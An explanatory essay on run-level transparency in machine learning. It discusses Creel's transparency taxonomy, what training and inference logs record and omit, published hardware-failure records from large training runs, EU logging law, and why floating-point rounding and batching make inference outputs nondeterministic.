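# Run-level transparency in machine learning: what logs, hardware records and physical inspection can show about a single run

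## What it means to know about a single run

Run-level transparency is knowledge of one particular execution of a computer program: which data went in, which hardware did the computing and what came out. In machine learning, a run is an execution that either trains a model or produces outputs from a trained one. An engineer can understand every line of the code without knowing which files a given server loaded last Tuesday, whether its memory held them correctly or what it returned. Engineers want this knowledge to track down faults, and scientists want it before they believe a surprising result. Auditors and regulators have more difficulty getting it, since they mostly see whatever the owner of the machines chooses to show them.

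### Training, inference and the machines

A machine learning model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A language model's input is text, which software first splits into tokens, each a word or piece of a word with its own number. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Using a finished model this way is called inference.

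Training is how the weights get their values. It usually starts from random numbers and repeats one step a great many times. The software takes a batch (a small portion of the training data), computes the model's outputs for it, measures how wrong they are, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made them less wrong. In its simplest form the step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, g(t) for the gradient (the direction in which the error on the current batch rises fastest) and η for a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Each step begins from the weights that the previous step left behind. So an early mishap can carry through to the end, and the order of the batches makes a difference to the result. Software typically picks the starting weights and the batch order with a random number generator, which turns one starting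 number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence, so anyone who hopes to repeat a run needs to know it.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A server holding several accelerators is a node. A large training run often lasts weeks and spreads over many nodes that constantly exchange intermediate results. Something usually breaks during the run, so the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state from which the run can resume. The software also writes a run log, a record of inputs, settings, hardware, intermediate measurements and outputs.

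### Which algorithm, which code, which run

The term "run transparency" comes from the philosophy of science. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) divides knowledge of a computing system into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran in one instance, including the hardware and input data it used.

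A toy spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 1, and marks the message as spam if the result is above zero. One message contains "prize" (weight 2), "claim" (weight 1) and "meeting" (weight −0.5). The result is 1.5, so the filter marks the message as spam. The algorithm is sound and the code implements it correctly, but on one server a memory fault flips the bit that stores the sign of the weight for "prize". The weight is now −2, the result is −2.5, and the message goes to the inbox.

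Someone who knows the algorithm can work out by hand that the message should have been marked as spam, and someone who has read the code can confirm that it does this sum and no other. Neither can tell that one server let the message through, let alone why. With a record of the message, the server and the score of −2.5, anyone can repeat the sum elsewhere, get 1.5, and suspect that server. They would still have to guess the cause, because the record doesn't include the flipped bit unless someone also logged the weights as they were in memory.

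Each form of transparency can be missing for its own reasons. Creel's example of functional opacity is genetic programming, in which software creates new programs by swapping and mutating fragments of code and keeps those that perform best. People may know what class of algorithm this produced without knowing the algorithm itself. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty because they involve at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that it produces. An engineer can understand the learning algorithm perfectly and still have little idea what the network learned.

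Structural transparency means understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same quantity with two standard cosmology packages. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though the packages were popular and the mathematics was familiar.

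Creel writes that run transparency "requires analysis of one particular run on an individual machine using actual data". Creel's examples are cosmic rays that corrupt the data of balloon-borne telescopes and criminal risk scores built on skewed arrest records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) similarly defines "a computer simulation", strictly speaking, as one implementation on one computer, in one language and with one compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions), because changing any of these can change the results.

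Compilers make structure and run harder to separate. Creel puts a programmer's false assumption about a built-in Python function under structure, but clashes between a program and its translation into machine code under run. One workable test is whether a patient reader of the code and its documentation could have found the fault before anyone ran the program. Such a reader could have found the Python mistake, but not the flipped bit in the spam filter.

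### Why anyone should want it

One of Creel's two main reasons for wanting transparency is explanation. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon scientifically means identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, and a system that shows only its inputs and outputs gives no access to its parts.

The other is detecting artefacts. An artefact in a computing system is "a result or behavior that the designers did not expect or want", like the spam in the inbox. Often a computed result can be checked only by more computing, so the best check available is access to the process that produced it. In Creel's opening case, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep, about 100 out of every 600 million detected per second. This worries people because, if the sorting goes wrong, most of the evidence is in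 the data that the system threw away.

Paul Humphreys, whose work from 2004 on set the terms of the philosophical debate, was more resigned to opacity. He held that computer simulations are opaque because most of their steps cannot be inspected directly, and later defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". He thought that where such opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency, treat their models as black boxes and improve them by trial and error.

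Creel replies that speed, which Humphreys stressed, is not the real obstacle, because people can examine the code and the log after a computation finishes. Length is a real obstacle, since checking every step by hand can take longer than a lifetime. Even a complete trace may leave a reader unsure how the steps combine to produce the result. Creel adds that tracing one path from one input to one output does not make a whole program transparent. That seems right, but it matters less when the goal is to understand a single run, because someone who wants to know why the spam filter passed this message on this server needs only the one path.

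It is also unclear what counts as a relevant element. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presents this as a dilemma for Humphreys. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated atmosphere at a given time, a scientist can know something about them, and the simulation is not so opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Someone designing a log must similarly decide how fine-grained its entries should be, before knowing which fault will occur.

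Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), the other pessimists Creel answers, argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand a complex climate model analytically, that is, to say how far each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. The sub-models interact while the model runs. Programmers also patch them with kludges (local fixes that work but have no theoretical motive), and later parts come to depend on these. Creel accepts that kludges cause opacity and artefacts, but denies that tracing success or failure to a component would be enough for understanding. For example, the success of a well-known model of American elections can be traced to the state of the economy, but that does not explain how a strong economy produces votes.

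Climate scientists do locate errors in their models, though. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) describes a team at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research whose model produced temperatures that were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds. O'Loughlin concedes that a determined sceptic could answer that these components cause the error only in combination with the rest of the model. Still, the diagnosis was good enough to act on. It also depended on run-level knowledge, because the team had to know which configuration produced each output.

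### How independent the three forms are

Creel claims that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. For example, a textbook may give an algorithm without any code. A customer of a closed AI service may have a full record of their inputs and the service's outputs but not know its code or algorithm.

*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) is a Stanford undergraduate thesis in philosophy that credits Creel's guidance. Kearns accepts the scheme but doubts that the forms are equally far apart. Kearns argues that source code will, in some settings, give an acceptable description of the algorithm, but that knowing the algorithm does not reveal the code, because one algorithm can be implemented in many ways. Neither the algorithm nor the code includes facts about the hardware and input data.

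This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Creel denies only a *necessary* connection and allows that work on one form sometimes improves another. But the asymmetry matters, because publishing a program, however completely, reveals almost nothing about its runs. The account needs one correction for neural networks, whose source code reveals the learning algorithm but almost nothing about the learned one. The learned algorithm is in the weights, which are themselves the product of a run.

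### Is a picture of what a network learned a fact about a run?

Creel's classification of DeepDream as run transparency is hard to accept. DeepDream is a Google tool that produces images showing what a trained network responds to. The researchers began with an image of random noise, altered it repeatedly, and kept the alterations that the network scored as closer to a label such as "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps. The researchers took the arms to be an artefact and suggested that perhaps the training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it uncovered something about the training data.

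But the procedure needs only the weights. It uses no training log, list of training images or information about the machines, and any faithful copy of the weights would give much the same pictures. The pictures most directly show which features raise the score for "dumbbell". This is knowledge of the learned algorithm, as Creel acknowledges in crediting the pictures with "a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm is using", and it is functional transparency by Creel's definition. Oddly, Creel does classify a tool called LIME under functional transparency, although LIME explains a model's output for one given input and so seems, if anything, closer to a particular run.

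Visualisation seems better described as giving functional knowledge, from which people can make guesses about a past run. The best argument for counting it as knowledge of a run is that training is also a run, and the trained model carries traces of what went into it. But a trace only supports an inference. The researchers wrote "maybe", and somebody could have settled the matter by looking through the training images. The label has practical consequences. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, reads Creel as saying that, depending on the type of opacity, there are methods that make a model transparent enough for researchers' purposes. Someone who chose visualisation to find out which data a developer had used would get only a hint.

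### Do we need to see the run at all?

Another reply is that people can trust a result without looking inside the process that produced it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. Evidence of reliability includes validation against independent data, the expertise of the people who built the system, and the wider scientific debate about its results. Durán places Creel among those who look for justification inside the algorithm, and gives an example where looking inside does not help. Two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Understanding how the network picks out facial traits, however thoroughly, would not justify calling anyone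 a criminal based on its output.

This argument shows that transparency is not sufficient, but it applies poorly to run transparency. Hardware and input data are not part of an algorithm's inner workings, and Durán's own indicators of reliability include how people collect data and how they execute and maintain the program. More importantly, reliability here is a tendency to give correct outputs across a range of cases, and Durán accepts that a reliable system will sometimes give a wrong one. If the spam filter is right 999 times in 1,000, its user is justified in believing its verdict on the prize message, even though that verdict is wrong. Such an error may be tolerable for email, but it is less tolerable for a training run that takes months and happens once. Estimating how often a system fails also requires checking some of its runs.

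When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, their computer checked more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to verify by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies Creel's scheme to the proof. The algorithm and the code were both transparent, so mathematicians may trust that the program ran reliably, even though in practice they cannot inspect the run. This trust is defeasible, meaning that it holds until there is evidence against it. It is a sensible default, but it assumes that computers seldom make undetected errors, and reading the code cannot show whether that is true.

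How much of a run someone needs to see depends on what they are asking. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, who studied an AI recruitment tool at a municipality, separate questions that the design of a decision process can settle from questions that need information about a particular implementation or trace. Whether recruiters see a score before they decide would be a question about design, while the score one applicant got in March needs a trace. (They warn that their word "structural" refers to the design of the process and not, as in Creel, to code.)

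What it means to know about a run also depends on who is asking. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that a process is opaque to a particular person, given that person's means of access. Creel deliberately leaves out opacity that comes from concealment and writes about systems that puzzle even their skilled makers. But for an auditor or a rival government, concealment is most of the problem. The developer can open the log, rerun the job or inspect the hardware, while the outsider has only a file that the developer may have edited.

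Run transparency raises some questions that philosophers have mostly not discussed. What can a log establish, and what must its reader take on trust? Which hardware and data faults appear only during a run and can't be found by reading the code? What can be learned only with physical access to the machines?

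## What training and inference logs record

A training log is usually spread across several files and systems. The data loader, which reads the training data and hands out batches, writes part of it, and the training loop, which does the arithmetic of each step, writes another part. The scheduler, which assigns the job to servers, and the monitoring software on each server keep their own records. People also add notes in documents and chat channels. Finding out what happened at step 400,000 requires matching all of these records by timestamp, and some of them may no longer exist.

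### The fields of a training log

| Field | What writes it | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and order | Data loader | The documents in each batch, and any that the loader skipped |
| Code commit | Launch script | Edits that nobody committed |
| Software versions | Launch script | Drivers and firmware on individual servers |
| Settings and seeds | Training script | Changes during the run, and the state of the random number generator at each restart |
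| Device identifiers | Scheduler | Which device processed which part of a batch |
| Loss and gradient norm | Training loop | Each device's values before averaging |
| Hardware error counters | Drivers and monitoring software | Older readings |
| Restarts | Scheduler | The cause |
| Manual interventions | People | The reason, and sometimes the intervention itself |
| Checkpoints | Training loop | Most of the intermediate ones, to save space |

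Data, code, software and settings specify a run. The other fields record what happened during it, and they tend to get less attention. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer can record about a training run and tie to the finished model: dataset versions, code commits, the software environment, settings and seeds, the type of accelerator, start and end times, and a checksum of the log. The list omits individual devices, restarts and human interventions, so these are tied to the model only if the checksummed log contains them.

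A seed fixes the order of the data only if nothing interrupts the run. To resume after a restart, the software needs the state the random number generator had reached. With only the seed, it would begin the sequence again and could serve batches the model has already seen. The history of a training run includes the order in which the program applied the data, what it dropped under load, and the random state at every interruption. Stepanov and Novikov (2026) make the same point in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* about statistical analyses in which data arrive one observation at a time.

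Settings can also change during a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that it released that year. The engineers began with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the size twice, so a configuration file saved on the first day would have given the wrong batch size for almost the whole run. They also changed the mix of training data several times, adding non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages and cutting back material they had come to regard as low quality. They made the final pre-trained weights by averaging several late checkpoints, so those weights never existed in the training loop itself.

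A code commit identifies an exact version of the program in a system such as Git, but it doesn't include edits an engineer made on the server and forgot to commit. Software versions can also differ between servers. Meta (2024) reported that these differences seldom stop servers from working together, except for differences in the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, but that consistency matters a great deal for debugging. Llama 3 was trained on about 2,000 servers, and a log with one version number for the whole job is accurate only if they all ran that version.

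Device identifiers matter because a fault is often confined to one chip, but companies that rent their servers may not have them. A customer may log the name of a virtual machine without ever learning which physical chips it ran on. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, warn of hardware differences and "invisible" states in cloud capacity that vendors present as uniform.

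At every step the training loop writes down the loss, which measures the error on the current batch, and usually the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

where n is the number of weights. A sudden jump in either is often the first sign of trouble. But for Llama 3 405B the norm squeezes 405 billion numbers into one, and squaring discards their signs. Suppose that a memory fault flips the sign of one entry in the gradient, as it did to the weight for "prize" in the spam filter. The logged norm would be exactly what it would have been without the fault.

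Hardware counters have a similar weakness, since they register only events that someone built a detector for. *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, by Prabhudev and Ketkar, describes how Google Cloud tracks reliability. Google Cloud's figures cover the interruptions that its systems can observe, such as GPU error codes. The software company ZenML's summary of Meta's experience, which is weaker evidence because it is second-hand, lists limited telemetry among the reasons accelerators are less reliable than ordinary processors.

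The scheduler can record that a job died, but someone has to infer the cause. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, which draws on 11 months of data from two clusters, describes a method that looks for warnings within a window of time around the failure. This method can identify the wrong cause. If one server crashes, the others wait for its reply until they time out, and in the log those timeouts look like a network fault.

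Restarts also make step numbers repeat in the log. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the settings that Meta uses in production: a checkpoint every 250 seconds, 60 seconds to detect a fault and six minutes to restart the job. On average a fault strikes halfway between two checkpoints, so the job loses about nine minutes each time. After restarting, the software repeats the steps it had done since the last checkpoint, so the log has two entries for each of them. Only the later entry records an update that contributed to the final weights.

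### The record of one inference request

An inference log consists of many small records, one per request. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund. The airline's software puts hidden instructions in front of her question and adds the earlier conversation and a few paragraphs of refund policy from a database. It sends all this to an AI company, which may add its own instructions. The company's gateway fills in any settings the airline left out and picks a server. The inference engine on that server turns the text into tokens, runs the model and produces an answer, which a filter may change or block.

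A full record would contain the model version, the whole input as the model received it, the sampling settings, the server and the output. The gateway is best placed to record the model version, settings and server, while the inference engine is best placed to record the exact input and output tokens. The airline's software has to record where the policy paragraphs came from. The customer has only her question and the answer. The airline knows what it sent, but usually not what the AI company added or which server ran the model.

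The model name in a request is often an alias that the company can point to new weights at any time, so the name may not identify the version that ran. A fingerprint of the weights would identify it, but customers seldom get one.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Logs often leave out the seed for the random choices and any values the customer didn't set. They also rarely show which other customers' requests were in the same batch, although those requests can slightly alter the arithmetic. Many logs keep the text but not the tokens, and more than one sequence of tokens can produce the same text.

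### How much of a run fits in storage

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 of them, so 4 bytes are more than enough for each token's number:

15.6 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 62 terabytes

The storage system for the run could hold 240 petabytes. The complete sequence of training tokens would take up about 0.03% of that, and writing it at the system's sustained speed of 2 terabytes a second would take half a minute.

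The model's internal values are a different matter. For every token, each of the 126 layers passes on a vector of 16,384 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes per token

15.6 × 10¹² tokens × 4.1 megabytes ≈ 64 exabytes

That is roughly 270 times the capacity of the storage system, and writing it at the sustained speed would take a year. A single step of 16 million tokens late in the run would produce about 66 terabytes of vectors, more than the token record for the entire run. These vectors are only a small part of what the model computes, which also includes the gradients and, within each layer, vectors of 53,248 numbers.

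The weights take more storage than the inputs but less than the internal values. At 2 bytes each, one copy takes 810 gigabytes. The run had about a million steps, so keeping the weights after every step would need more than three times the available storage, but a copy every thousand steps would fit in under a petabyte. Developers can keep a run's inputs in full, but they have to sample the internal values or recompute them later from a checkpoint and the corresponding batch.

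The same calculation applies to inference. Logging a 10,000-token input takes 40 kilobytes, while logging the corresponding vectors from a model like Llama 3 405B takes about 41 gigabytes.

### What published logs have shown

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, together with the logbook its engineers kept during training. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports that the run used 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers, and the team estimated that there were also over 70 automatic restarts. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate (the η of the training step). They also tried switching to a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to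 the weights. The learning rate over the run therefore depended partly on decisions people made during training, and nobody could reconstruct it from the code.

The Llama 3 training record consists mainly of counts of interruptions, sorted by cause. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for upgrades or configuration changes, and 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned stops, GPU main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result without signalling an error. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual intervention.

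The counts are more trustworthy than the percentages printed next to them. The counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. The error seems to be in the entry for faulty GPUs, which the report gives as 30.1% although 148 out of 419 is 35%. Based on the counts, GPU problems of all kinds account for 64% of the unplanned stops, not the published 58.7%. They are the majority either way, but readers can correct the figure only because Meta published the counts.

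Some of the findings would have been hard to predict from the code. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. One slow GPU could hold up thousands of others while looking like a communication problem, and a broken link between GPUs could stall the job without a clear error code. The engineers diagnosed such cases with a "flight recorder" that logs communication between GPUs. It writes to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest, and saves the contents when a job hangs. They switched on more computationally intensive tracing only when they needed it, so the level of detail in the record varied during the run.

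Meta's newer figures come from Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) during the training of the Muse Wonder models, since improved to more than 54,000. Useful work made up over 85% of pre-training runs and over 90% of reinforcement learning runs. Llama 3's training had one unplanned interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, if all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout. The rate per GPU therefore seems to have changed little in two years despite new hardware, although the two figures may not count the same events. At one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes.

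The Russian trade site ServerNews, relaying The Register, reported in October 2026 that Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators, and that Meta cut this to about 11 within a year. Eleven a day is one per 17,500 GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate that Lee and colleagues give. The figures presumably cover different periods or define an interruption differently, but checking this would require the underlying log. ServerNews also reports that Meta keeps eight of every 72 GPUs idle as spares to replace any that fail. The set of chips doing the work can therefore change many times in a run, so a list of devices from the first day, like the settings from the first day, may not describe the rest of the run.

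All of these are a company's summaries of its own records, but some open projects publish the records themselves. For its OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI has released the training data, code, metrics and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, along with instructions for retrieving the exact tokens in a given batch. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, plans and discusses its experiments in public and posts metrics during runs. Its account of training a 32-billion-weight model describes repeated loss spikes that led the team to change the architecture partway through. An outsider can use this material to dispute the team's diagnosis, which would not be possible with only a table of totals.

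### Legal duties to keep logs, and limits on keeping them

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of high-risk systems (Article 19) and organisations that use them (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

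The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

None of the three articles requires a developer to keep the log of a training run. The Act does require technical documentation on how developers trained certain models and systems, but a developer can write that description without saving any loss values. For most systems, Article 12 also does not specify which fields to log. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Many engineers use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, which defines fields for the temperature, the seed and the number of tokens. Usefully, it has separate fields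 for the model the customer requested and the one that responded. By default it leaves out the text of prompts and answers.

There is good reason for that default, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relatives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and restricts its use for other purposes. It may therefore be unlawful to keep an inference log that would be ideal for tracing a fault, or lawful to keep it for security but not to let a researcher browse it. Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the AI company retains nothing, so nobody can examine their requests afterwards.

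In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names from a log is easier than removing everything that could identify someone, particularly when users have described their lives.

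### What a complete log leaves open

If Meta had kept every field for Llama 3 405B and every entry were true, a reader could look up the documents in batch 500,000, the loss on them and the GPUs that processed them, but not what the model learned from them. In Creel's terms, this is run transparency without functional transparency. Meta could train the model again without that batch and compare the two models, but this would require another full run to study just one of a million batches.

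Inference logs have the same limit. If the airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the log may show that the database returned an old policy, which would explain the error. If the input was correct, the log can show at most the probability the model gave each token. Explaining those probabilities requires understanding the algorithm the model learned.

A log also can't contain what no instrument measured. Meta noticed the effect of midday heat because it tracked training speed closely enough to see a change of 1–2%. A smaller effect, or one on a quantity that nobody was tracking, would not have appeared in the log. Repeating that part of the run from a checkpoint with more instruments switched on can supply the missing measurements, but only if the second run does the same thing as the first.

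## Why the same model gives different results on different runs

Two runs often differ even when the weights, input and settings are the same. Engineers call this nondeterminism, and random sampling explains only part of it. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, hosted models sometimes answer the same question in different words. This happens because the way computers round numbers interacts with the way servers divide their work between customers.

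### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. If the format keeps three digits, 1,230 and 23.4 both fit exactly, but their sum is 1,253.4, and the computer rounds it to 1,250. Since it rounds after every addition, the total can depend on which numbers it adds first. In the usual format of an ordinary computer, which keeps about 16 digits,

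(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change any digit that the computer keeps of 1e20, so it disappears. In the second, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 comes in. The example is from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. Its researchers also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up in each order, and got 102 different totals.

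Language models usually run in formats with far fewer digits, which save memory and time. A common one, bfloat16, keeps between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bfloat16 stores as exactly 1. A model's layers consist largely of long sums, so there are many places where the order of addition can change the result.

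### From a busy server to a different answer

A language model server would give the same outputs again if it processed exactly the same requests in the same batches. But a customer can't control what other customers send, so the same request can get different outputs on different runs. People often attribute the differences instead to the order in which a GPU's processors finish. In an operation called an atomic add, each processor adds its number as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition changes between runs. Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models normally don't use atomic adds to compute their outputs. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit.

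*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how other people's requests can change the order in which a GPU adds the numbers for one request. Suppose a GPU has two processors and must add up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request in the batch. If there is only one request, the software splits its row to keep both processors busy, and the GPU computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor can take whole rows, and the GPU adds each row from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

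Two legitimate ways of adding the same four numbers can give different totals because of rounding. Suppose a computer adds the row 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, rounding each result to three significant digits. If it adds from left to right, each sum of 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds each half of the row first, it gets 1,000 and 8, which add up to 1,008 and round to 1,010.

Suppose someone sends the airline's chatbot the same question at 3 a.m. and at noon. The server is busier at noon, so the batch is larger. For the larger batch, the software chooses different kernels (the routines that carry out single operations on the chip), which add the numbers in a different order. Each layer then passes slightly different values to the next, and the probabilities of the possible tokens shift a little. Usually one token is much more probable than the rest, so the output stays the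 same. But Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software then writes a different word, and the words after it depend on that change.

To measure how often this happens, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with the temperature at zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

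Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern over many prompts. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with changing batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they seldom matched again for more than a few tokens.

A model's wording can change between runs without changing its final answer. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Overall accuracy moved by about 0.3 percentage points, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. These changes are therefore less of a concern for someone comparing models than for someone who relied on an answer that changed.

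Other requests in the batch may affect mixture-of-experts models more directly. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) reports that other requests can change which experts a token uses, partly because each expert has limited capacity. However, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, included such models in the tests and found that results depended on the number of other requests but never on their content. The effect of content probably depends on whether the software limits how many tokens an expert may take.

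### The price of repeatable inference

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. But on a smaller model, the kernels slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the researchers improved one of them.

The slowdown can also spread to customers who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. They propose instead generating tokens the fast way, recomputing recent ones in batches of a fixed shape, and discarding any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

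Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy tokens, and process each new prompt on its own. In their measurements, one step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with their method. The padding is wasteful when few customers are active. They tested repeatability directly on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each, though they also support it with a proof.

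The most recent of these methods also slows inference the least. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels. Their system fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular inference engines. It has to be tuned to the expected traffic, and in the worst case they tried, settings tuned for the wrong traffic made it about four times slower. New settings may also change the outputs, so the log should record which settings were used.

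The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further and made the arithmetic of both training and inference repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" and lists hardware and software debugging among the benefits. Performance overhead alone therefore looks like a weaker excuse for unrepeatable runs than it was in 2025.

Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored answers. One program generates the answers, and another calculates how probable each token was before adjusting the weights. If the two programs round differently, the second uses slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues tested this on a training recipe already known to be unstable. With standard software, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs used identical arithmetic, training remained stable.

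### Chips, number formats and seeds

Runs can differ in the type and number of GPUs as well as in batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 points in another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, and zero in a 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was about one point.

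Cankaya ranks the causes roughly by how much they change the numbers. Number format comes first, then the software routine for attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to each other), then the type of chip. Batch size ranks lower. Different physical cards of the same chip model gave identical results. The effects of software updates were less predictable. Moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

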